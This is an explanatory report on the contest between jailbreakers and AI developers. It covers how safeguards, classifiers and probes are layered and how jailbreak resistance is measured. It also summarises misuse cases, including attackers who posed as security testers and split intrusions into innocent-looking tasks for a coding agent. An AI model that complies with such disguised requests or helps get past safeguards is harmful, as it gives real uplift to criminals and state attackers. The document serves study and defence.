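# The arms race between jailbreakers and AI developers, and whether it raises or lowers risk

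## What a jailbreak is and how the race could change risk

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or using an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or a chemical weapon, and add further checks around them. People have been getting round these safeguards since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and developers have been closing the gaps for about as long. The potential harm from a jailbreak has grown as models have become more capable. Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5, the version on general sale, is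 the same underlying model with much heavier safeguards.

Some definitions of a jailbreak are broader than others. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, also covers changes to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Explained*, a primer that the *Business Standard* ran in November 2026, Kumari points out that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anyone has hacked a company or stolen its data. The damage depends on what the model can do and what it has access to.

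### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic also sorts jailbreaks by how far they get past its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. The company tunes its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. As a result, the classifiers block some harmless requests, known as false positives. A minor jailbreak only gets requests in the safety margin past the classifiers, so the user obtains something that was very unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

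A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm often takes several steps, and a trick that works for one step may fail at the next. Anthropic gives this as a reason for rating broad jailbreaks as more severe.

The term "universal jailbreak" has a loose definition and a strict one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which stress-tests the safeguards of leading companies, uses the loose one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts any attack that works across a range of malicious requests for a given model. By December 2025, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in this sense in every system they had tried, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict definition, which requires a procedure,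 automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as it would without restrictions. A technique that needs an expert to rework every question could meet the first definition but not the second. When a company announces that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in its model, the meaning of the claim therefore depends on which definition the company is using.

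### Why models can be jailbroken at all

Safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey by the industry body Frontier Model Forum of its members' practices, describes current safety training as changing surface behaviour but not underlying capabilities. Developers can try to remove the knowledge by filtering the training data, but the same biology can help one person design a vaccine and another modify a pathogen. A model can also piece together a missing subject from related material left in the data.

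Wei and colleagues, in *Jailbroken* (2023), gave what became the two standard explanations of why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can frame a request so that these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language and reasoning from far more text than it learns safety from, so it can understand kinds of request that its safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still relies on both explanations.

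Both stem from an older problem. A model learns from examples how to tell one kind of input from another, but what it learns is approximate, so someone who searches hard enough can find an input that it misclassifies. Researchers described such inputs for image classifiers in 2013, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's models, still calls the problem unsolved. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the US policy group ARI, quotes the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying that researchers wrote over 9,000 papers on it in ten years "and got nowhere".

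An ordinary software bug is easier to fix than a jailbreak because it usually sits in identifiable lines of code, which a programmer can rewrite and test. A model has no faulty line to rewrite, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers acting together. A patch (any change to a deployed system meant to stop a known jailbreak) therefore tends to involve more training on examples of the attack, or a better classifier. This makes the attack and close variants less likely to work, but usually does not stop them entirely. It can also make the model refuse legitimate requests, such as medical questions, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. The repair is also hard to check, since a prompt that fails once may succeed on a second try.

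The difference between software vulnerabilities and jailbreaks is one of degree. No software is free of vulnerabilities, and Anthropic claims only that they are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of attacks from a few examples.

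### What a request passes through

No single safeguard is reliable on its own, so developers combine several, an approach they call defence in depth. Some safeguards are in place before anyone uses the model. The developer may filter dangerous material out of the training data, and then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It may also control access by checking who its customers are or by reserving less restricted versions for vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

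A classifier reads each incoming request and can block it. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse. While the model writes an answer, probes (small classifiers that need little compute and take the model's internal activity as input) can flag signs of harmful content, and another classifier can check the text as it is generated and cut it off. Later, automated systems and sometimes human reviewers search the logs for patterns of misuse. The developer can then suspend or ban an account or, in severe cases, go to the police.

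Developers use the reviewers' findings in the next patch. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that also pays cash for reported jailbreaks, buys them on the black market when the price is low enough for an amateur to afford, and updates its models every 24 hours.

How much protection stacked defenses add depends on whether they fail independently. ARI gives the example of five layers that each stop 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, one attack in 100,000 gets through. But independence is doubtful, because wording that one classifier misclassifies may well get past a second classifier trained on similar data. In that case, considerably more attacks would get through.

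Most of these defenses do not protect an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Whoever runs a copy can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the trained refusals, as AISI notes, and the developer cannot patch a copy it does not host.

### Who takes part

The contest began largely as a hobby. Hackers started jailbreaking ChatGPT as soon as it came out (O'Brien, 2023). Early in 2023 Alex Albert set up a website where visitors could post jailbreaks and vote on them, and he told a reporter that getting a forbidden answer was "kind of like a video game" (Taipei Times, 2023). *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 real-world jailbreak prompts and sorted them into 131 families, most of them very small. Tech Monitor reported at the time that testers on the defending side looked for attacks that worked and added them to the chatbot's training data. In July 2023 academics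 at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety showed that anyone could get round the guardrails of the leading chatbots, as Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times*.

Hobbyists still try to jailbreak models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after it went on sale in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. But much of the work is now professional. Developers pay staff, contractors and bounty hunters for red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission, or in good faith, to find its weaknesses. Academics look for general methods and publish them. Government testers, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine safeguards in cooperation with the companies. Independent groups, such as the non-profit FAR.AI, run their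 own tests.

Criminals and terrorists want the forbidden output itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Russian cybercriminals who have already used jailbreaks, and reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Developers are the defenders, but they also have a stake in the results, because they hire many of the attackers and grade findings that affect their own reputation.

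### A simple expression for risk

A count of jailbreaks says little about danger, since a hundred minor ones may matter less than one that helps with a weapon. A rough expression does better:

**risk = attempts × chance that the safeguards fail × harm enabled beyond the attacker's next-best tool**

Attempts are serious efforts at misuse over some period, such as a year. The second term, the attack success rate, is the share of real attackers' attempts that would get a harmful answer. The last term depends on uplift, which is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what their next-best tool allows. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines uplift as the advantage that a strong, guarded model gives an attacker over a weaker model that refuses nothing. Clymer and colleagues make a similar comparison for overall risk. They estimate the risk with the AI assistant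 deployed and its safeguards in place, then subtract the risk that would exist without the assistant.

The next-best tool keeps changing. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new, even though the model's behaviour would be identical. The next-best tool can also be a competitor's model, since an attacker who fails against the best-guarded model can try the worst-guarded one. FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the cost of reliably jailbreaking them varied more than a hundredfold.

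The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate a case in which a developer's new model is more capable than its previous one and the safeguards fail one-tenth as often.

| | Attempts a year | Chance that safeguards fail | Harm per success beyond next-best tool | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10,000 | 10% | 1 | 1,000 |
| New model, somewhat more useful to attackers | 10,000 | 1% | 4 | 400 |
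| New model, far more useful to attackers | 10,000 | 1% | 30 | 3,000 |

The safeguards improve by the same amount in both of the lower rows, but risk falls by more than half in one and triples in the other. A tenfold rise in harm per successful jailbreak would cancel the improvement. If publicity about jailbreaks also doubled the number of attempts, a fivefold rise would be enough.

The terms can also affect each other. Safeguards that take weeks to beat will deter some people from trying, so they can reduce the number of attempts as well as the success rate. The last term, harm beyond the next-best tool, can fall without making the world safer. Suppose a rival releases an unguarded model nearly as capable as the one in the bottom row, and this term drops from 30 to 2. The guarded model's risk falls to 200, but the world is no safer because attackers now have the rival's model. The expression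 measures only the risk that one model adds, so estimating the total also requires looking at what attackers can get elsewhere.

### The two positions

People who think the race lowers risk argue that someone will look for weaknesses in AI models anyway, so it is better for friendly testers to find them in today's models than for criminals to find them in stronger ones. Anthropic says it and its safety partners should be the first to find major jailbreaks and should fix them before malicious actors can use them. Each round also gives developers new training examples, better classifiers and staff who have practised responding. If those carry over to the next model, jailbreaks become less likely to succeed before each success can do more harm. Security researchers have long made a similar argument about software, that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

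Safeguards can be useful without being perfect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a strategy of ensuring that jailbreaks are either narrow or require a lot of resources to produce, and of using monitoring to catch what gets through. AISI also expects some misuse to get past any safeguard, partly because a given level of capability becomes cheaper to build over time. It still sees value in delay, because strong defences on the most capable systems can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

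Sceptics doubt that the defenders learn the most. Anyone who reads a powerful jailbreak on social media can use it until the developer patches it, and the general idea can still work after the patch. Visible attacks may also provoke harmful reactions. A developer under pressure can block so many borderline requests that security staff struggle to use the model for defence. A government can pull a whole product over a narrow finding, which was Anthropic's complaint when it suspended Fable 5 under a US order in June 2026.

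Testing can also give false assurance. A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against new ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who knew the defence could get past most existing guardrails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more outside testing, observe that developers like to boast of surviving it and have an incentive to understate what the testers found. If a good test result leads a company to release a more capable model than it otherwise would have, patching has reduced the rate of successful jailbreaks but increased the harm from each one.

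Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions: whether a patch made for this year's model still protects next year's, and whether attackers would have found the same jailbreak on their own. If both answers are yes, the case for open red-teaming is very strong. If patches do not carry over, they mostly delay attacks on a model that will soon be retired, though that delay could still be worth the money if AISI is right about the buffer.

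## Measuring whether attackers or defenders are gaining

Researchers test the chance that safeguards fail more often than the other two terms in the risk expression. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that FAR.AI ran 1,500 jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and none worked reliably. Yet OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), says that AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to its launch that month, often within hours. These findings can both be true because the two teams attacked in different ways and had different amounts of help.

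### Attack success rate

The most common measure is the attack success rate. To estimate it, a tester applies a jailbreak to each request in a list of harmful requests and counts how many get a harmful answer within a fixed number of tries.

A model's measured attack success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first try and the other on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, but with a limit of five it is zero for the second. Repeating a prompt can also succeed by chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. If a jailbreak works once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent, sending it a hundred times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful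 answer.

In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) studied this randomness by fixing different openings for a model's answer and sampling many continuations of each. Some models that had given a safe answer also produced dangerous ones in these samples. They also found that the strongest attack on an undefended model may no longer be the strongest once the defence has adapted to it, so a ranking of attacks can go out of date quickly.

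Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies count any answer without an explicit refusal, while others require an answer that achieves the harmful aim. The grader is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. When FAR.AI's staff checked their automatic graders against human judgements of 600 answers, the graders missed 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2% of the other answers.

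Results also depend on which safeguards the tester leaves switched on. OpenAI runs one of its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in use. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this test as GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had added new probes of the model's internal activity, and a test of the model alone cannot detect any improvement from them.

The biggest problem is that testers often use old attacks, even though an attacker can invent new ones. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 recent defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the designers of the defences had reported success rates near zero.

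### The fall in safety score under attack

Some models will answer a harmful request that nobody has disguised, so an attack success rate can blame the jailbreak for failures that would have happened anyway. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, deals with this by testing each request both plain and disguised. The difference is the resilience gap:

**resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack**

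Maple and colleagues measured it for eight open-weight models, using 264 requests in 11 categories of harm, and reported results for 11 attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so it must have averaged close to zero for the five larger ones.

Three of the larger models even gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust to the attacks, but they may instead have failed to understand the disguised requests, or recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused regardless of content. In the last case, they would also refuse harmless requests written in the same style.

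The gap can also mislead because a model that is unsafe from the start has less safety to lose. In the MLCommons results, the share of unsafe answers rose from under 2% to about 17% for violent crime but fell from 20% to 18% for sexual content. The models ended up about equally unsafe in both categories, but the gap is 15 points for violent crime and negative for sexual content, so it is useful only alongside the two rates it comes from.

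It also does not yet show a trend. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop to 7.57 as a large improvement, because the models, requests, attacks and graders had all changed.

### Adding classifiers to the test

Most academic studies attack models without the classifiers that companies usually put around them. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, which appeared at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They ran ten published attacks on seven models and checked whether six classifiers would flag the prompt or the answer.

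The classifiers made a large difference. One attack succeeded 99% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, but on average only 4% of its attempts got past a classifier. Against GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the figures were 97% and 8%. The 4% and 8% figures overstate the attacker's success, because they include attempts that the classifier missed but the model refused. At least one classifier could detect nearly every attack in the study.

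The two classifiers that stopped the most attacks also flagged harmless prompts. Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a classifier, flagged 14%. LlamaGuard flagged only 6% of the harmless prompts and caught 96% of the undisguised harmful ones, but it let through more jailbreaks than the other two.

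The harmless prompts were deliberately close to dangerous subjects, so false positives should be rarer in everyday use. But most everyday requests are harmless, so even a low false positive rate can block many of them. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches.

OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they hinder some legitimate users. The increase could come from catching more attacks or from stopping more ordinary security work. Without a false positive rate, nobody can tell how much of it is useful.

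Xin and colleagues' results probably make the defenders look stronger than they are, because the team ran the attacks as published. Most of those attacks targeted models without classifiers, and a determined attacker would adapt them to beat the classifier too.

### Expert hours

To avoid relying on old attacks, AISI has experts look for new ones and times how long they take. In the best-known comparison, AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and over 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours.

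This is a substantial gain for the defenders, but the two times are not directly comparable. The expert broke the first model with a jailbreak that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The second model required a new jailbreak, so the expert hours include the time spent discovering it. If its discoverer had published it, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes.

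The result also depends heavily on the type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that AISI's team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The company had concentrated its defences on biology. The time also varied widely between companies, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about 5 hours for others.

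Davies calls time a rough metric, and one reason is that the testers keep learning. Whenever defenders improved, Davies's team came up with more sophisticated attacks. If the experts are better this year than last, safeguards could be stronger even if breaking them takes the same number of hours. The team had still broken every model it tried, so measuring time can show that attacks are getting harder even while the success rate stays at 100%.

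Greater capability does not seem to explain much of the improvement. More capable models should be quicker to see what an attacker is doing, but AISI found little sign that they resist attacks better. In data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models withstood attacks (an R² of 0.097). In some cases greater capability may even help the attacker, who can converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring system does not understand.

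AISI concludes that safeguards improve mainly because companies spend effort on building, testing and deploying them. The competition data are only evidence against the rival explanation, since nobody measured spending directly. But other evidence fits AISI's conclusion. The 40-fold increase followed investment in extra classifiers and safety training, and protection is strongest in biology, where companies have invested most. The bare GPT-5.6 Sol model resists jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, although it is more capable.

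AISI's newer results for GPT-5.6 Sol concern cyberattacks. The universal jailbreaks it found allowed the model to carry out long tasks, including finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and did not appear to reduce its skill. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block these jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Comparing these "hours" with the 7 hours for biology doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving, because the type of harm was different and OpenAI had given the testers unusual help. They could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the system that enforced it, and they learned at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This help makes sense if the aim is to find weaknesses before launch, but a criminal would have none of it and would probably need longer.

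OpenAI's own search shows that the same safeguards can look different when measured another way. The company used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, a model using the best of these jailbreaks solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10%, and after further fixes it was zero. That zero applies to one known attack, and AISI's testers, who could invent new ones, kept getting through.

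### Money

FAR.AI's leaderboard assigns a price to jailbreaks. Its testers collected 67 common techniques, mostly from public sources. A computer randomly generated 1,000 combinations of them, and an experienced red-teamer created another 500 by hand. The testers tried all 1,500 on each model in five areas of harm.

To save money, Timm and colleagues tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in a given area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set. A universal jailbreak in this sense may work in only one area of harm.

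| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of finding one by random search, any area | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
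| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The expert's advantage is larger than the raw counts show, because the expert had half as many attempts. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the shares were 46% and 2%. However, the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more successfully. Random search and the expert did best in the same areas, which suggests that an inexpensive automated search can show a company where its safeguards are weak.

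The dollar figures estimate what an attacker would spend on average to find one universal jailbreak. Roughly, Timm and colleagues multiply the price of an attempt by the number of attempts needed to check a combination and by the number of combinations an attacker must try. They also correct for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are less useful than ten different tricks.

The estimate assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and tests sensibly. If the attacker skips the cheap first stage, the typical cost rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models stays the same, so it is more reliable than the prices.

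The entries of "over $14,200" appear wherever random search found nothing, and they are a statistical lower limit that depends on the size of the test. A model that would cost $15,000 to break and one that would cost $15 million would both get this entry. The leaderboard therefore shows that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to break than the other two, but not how much harder. The testers also found no universal jailbreaks in those companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the test cannot show whether the newer models are better defended.

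FAR.AI's attacks were also static, meaning the testers did not adjust them in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them at this scale would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. This largely explains why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations but AISI's experts could still jailbreak it. The testers also used ordinary chat, whereas AISI's jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model uses tools. OpenAI considers such tasks the main source of serious cyber risk.

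The testers checked whether answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether they were correct. An easy jailbreak is therefore evidence of weak safeguards but only indirect evidence of uplift.

### Computation

Security engineers have long rated a system by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this measure to jailbreaks. They add up the computation used by the target model, any second model that helps write the attack, and the grader, then find how much is needed for half the harmful requests to succeed.

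Their results show that similar success rates can hide large differences in how much computation an attack needs. A simple attack that wraps each request in a ready-made template succeeded within ten tries 99% of the time on a small version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, and 94% of the time on a version 14 times the size. Yet reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computation on the large version. The difference was 20-fold for a more elaborate attack, which uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that gets it to comply.

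More safety training did not always make attacks harder. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared another small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. Two kinds of attack became harder, but the search for an unlocking string became easier, and its success rate rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only the first two kinds would have reported an improvement.

Computation can be compared across very different attacks, but it leaves out other requirements that may matter more to a criminal, such as skill, time and replacements for banned accounts. The amounts of computation in this study were also too small to deter anyone. Even the most demanding attack took one graphics chip between one and three minutes per request. An attacker can sometimes reduce the computation further by developing an attack on a small open-weight model and reusing it on a larger one,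 but only 15% of requests succeeded in the study's test of this.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, examined what happens when both sides keep committing more resources. The defender used adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking one's own model and adding the successful attacks to its training examples. On several tasks, the first five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

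Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute the attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more. For a model of any given size, the attacker had the advantage, because it could keep up with a doubling of the defender's compute by less than doubling its own. If both doubled, attacks succeeded more often. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, defending a large enough model would eventually take less compute than attacking it.

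That is the most hopeful long-run result for defenders in this literature, but it rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and the leading systems of 2026 probably have far more. Most of the tasks involved classifying text, for example as spam or ordinary email, though this makes the results relevant to the classifiers that guard chatbots. Training against attacks at the end of a prompt also didn't reliably protect the model when the attacker moved the same kind of text to the beginning.

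The study also supports AISI's view of capability. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Size helped mainly by letting a model learn more from each training example, so a company still had to do the training.

### Who is ahead, by provider and type of harm

Defenders have made the clearest progress against biological misuse. AISI's increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours was in this area, and this was the only area where FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Grok's safeguards improved here even though its developer is otherwise near the bottom of the table. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better, and sometimes worse, in the other four areas.

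Cyber safeguards lag behind those for biology. On difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk material in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. This may be partly because defenders and attackers ask for much the same help with software flaws, so a strict classifier blocks a lot of useful work. AISI says that harms are generally easier to guard against when fewer legitimate uses resemble them. Companies' safeguards differ most on chemical weapons and explosives. Anyone with FAR.AI's tools could find a universal jailbreak for either on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for a few hundred dollars at most, while the same search found none on the other two models.

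Differences between companies now matter as much as change over time. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent about a year or more improving layered defences, and Timm and colleagues credit that work for the companies' results. But because attackers can switch models, the safeguards on the least protected capable model may matter more than the industry average.

The evidence on these two companies' models suggests that someone who copies and combines published jailbreaks now has little chance of success in the most dangerous areas, which was not true of leading models in 2024. A well-resourced expert team can still jailbreak them, at least in cybersecurity and with inside information. The attacker who matters most for the risk estimate is probably a skilled criminal who has a few weeks to work and can't see the classifiers. None of these tests measures how hard it would be for that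 person to jailbreak a model.

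## Who uses jailbreaks, and what they would use instead

Professional testers can show how hard a model is to jailbreak, but not who tries it in earnest or what those people use instead when they fail. The evidence on those questions is patchier, and comes from public collections of chats, developers' reports on banned users, and interviews with former terrorists. It also bears on the idea of an arms race, which assumes that attackers get more sophisticated as defences improve.

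### Do attackers escalate?

The largest study of real conversations found no sign that they do. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled 2.2 million chats from six public collections, most of them from general users of chatbots. The rest included chats from two red-teaming contests at the hacker conference DEF CON and from a site that encouraged people to share their wildest ChatGPT conversations.

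Software scored each side of a conversation for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and Creo and colleagues did not try to judge what users intended. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user did. This produced 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. The team then sampled 103,981 conversations, spread across the collections and outcomes, and compared them on 12 measures of complexity, including the range of vocabulary, how far a computer could compress the text, how hard it was to read and how well a small language model could predict it.

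The study found that jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary chat. It measured differences between groups on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, and the average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, which means that a random message from the wordier group would be longer than one from the other group about 60% of the time. Contest and sharing-site users also differed little from the general public.

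Only one collection, WildChat, had dates that allowed a comparison over time. Its users' messages stayed about as toxic and complex throughout. The models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attributed to OpenAI's updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Creo and colleagues therefore reject the arms-race picture. In a race, attacks would become more elaborate as defences improved, but everyday users seem to be limited by ordinary human ingenuity even as defences get better. Creo and colleagues conclude that developers can reach a stable advantage over these users, but they call it fragile because laypeople could copy a more sophisticated attack from academic research.

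That conclusion is reasonable for casual users, but the study doesn't support much more. Toxicity is a poor stand-in for jailbreaking. A polite request for malware scores low and counts as normal conversation, while an insult that gets an insult back counts as a successful jailbreak. Complex wording is also a poor measure of how sophisticated an attack is, since a short prompt may have taken an expert weeks to find. The team's evidence for a natural ceiling is that complexity does not follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, but the two alternatives they tested have no upper limit either. The improvement in safety is a single drop in one collection during one month of 2023.

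The study also provides almost no evidence about rare, skilled attackers. If one conversation in 100,000 were a serious attempt to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, the full collection would contain about 22 of them and the sample about one, far too few to noticeably change an average. Skilled attackers would probably also avoid a service that publishes its users' chats.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

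These users' requests became riskier but not more varied. The typical account used Claude for 16 catalogued attack techniques in both halves of the year. Requests to build attack tools became less common, and requests for help inside a network the user had already broken into became more common. Users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their score, so much of the rise in risk may come from fairly ordinary criminals giving harder work to a better model.

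Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to analyse. Still, their result is compatible with the study of ordinary chats. An attacker can do more harm each year with the same simple trick if the model keeps improving.

### Espionage

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes to be Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers posed as staff of security firms doing defensive tests and split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate.

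Claude mainly saved the group labour. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source ones. Claude also created extra work for the operators, who had to check everything because its reports contained errors, such as login details that did not work. The persistence of the activity eventually led to its detection, but by then the group had broken into some of its targets.

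Anthropic could read the group's requests, so its report is good evidence of what the model did. It is weaker evidence of who was responsible, because it contains no server addresses or similar traces that outsiders could check. MITRE's catalogue entry on the campaign refers more cautiously to a "likely China nexus". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and that its monitoring works.

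Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a more recent case. A Russian-speaking operator with apparent links to state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise the malware, and if so they rewrote it until the products no longer did. Attackers once had to do this rebuilding by hand. Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the operator, but its account has some outside support, because Microsoft had described the operator's method of infecting hotel wifi guests in July 2026.

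### Crime

Criminals get both labour and skill from these models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion scheme run with Claude Code, a North Korean job fraud, and a person with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The ransomware seller is the clearest example of uplift, since they probably could not have written the product alone.

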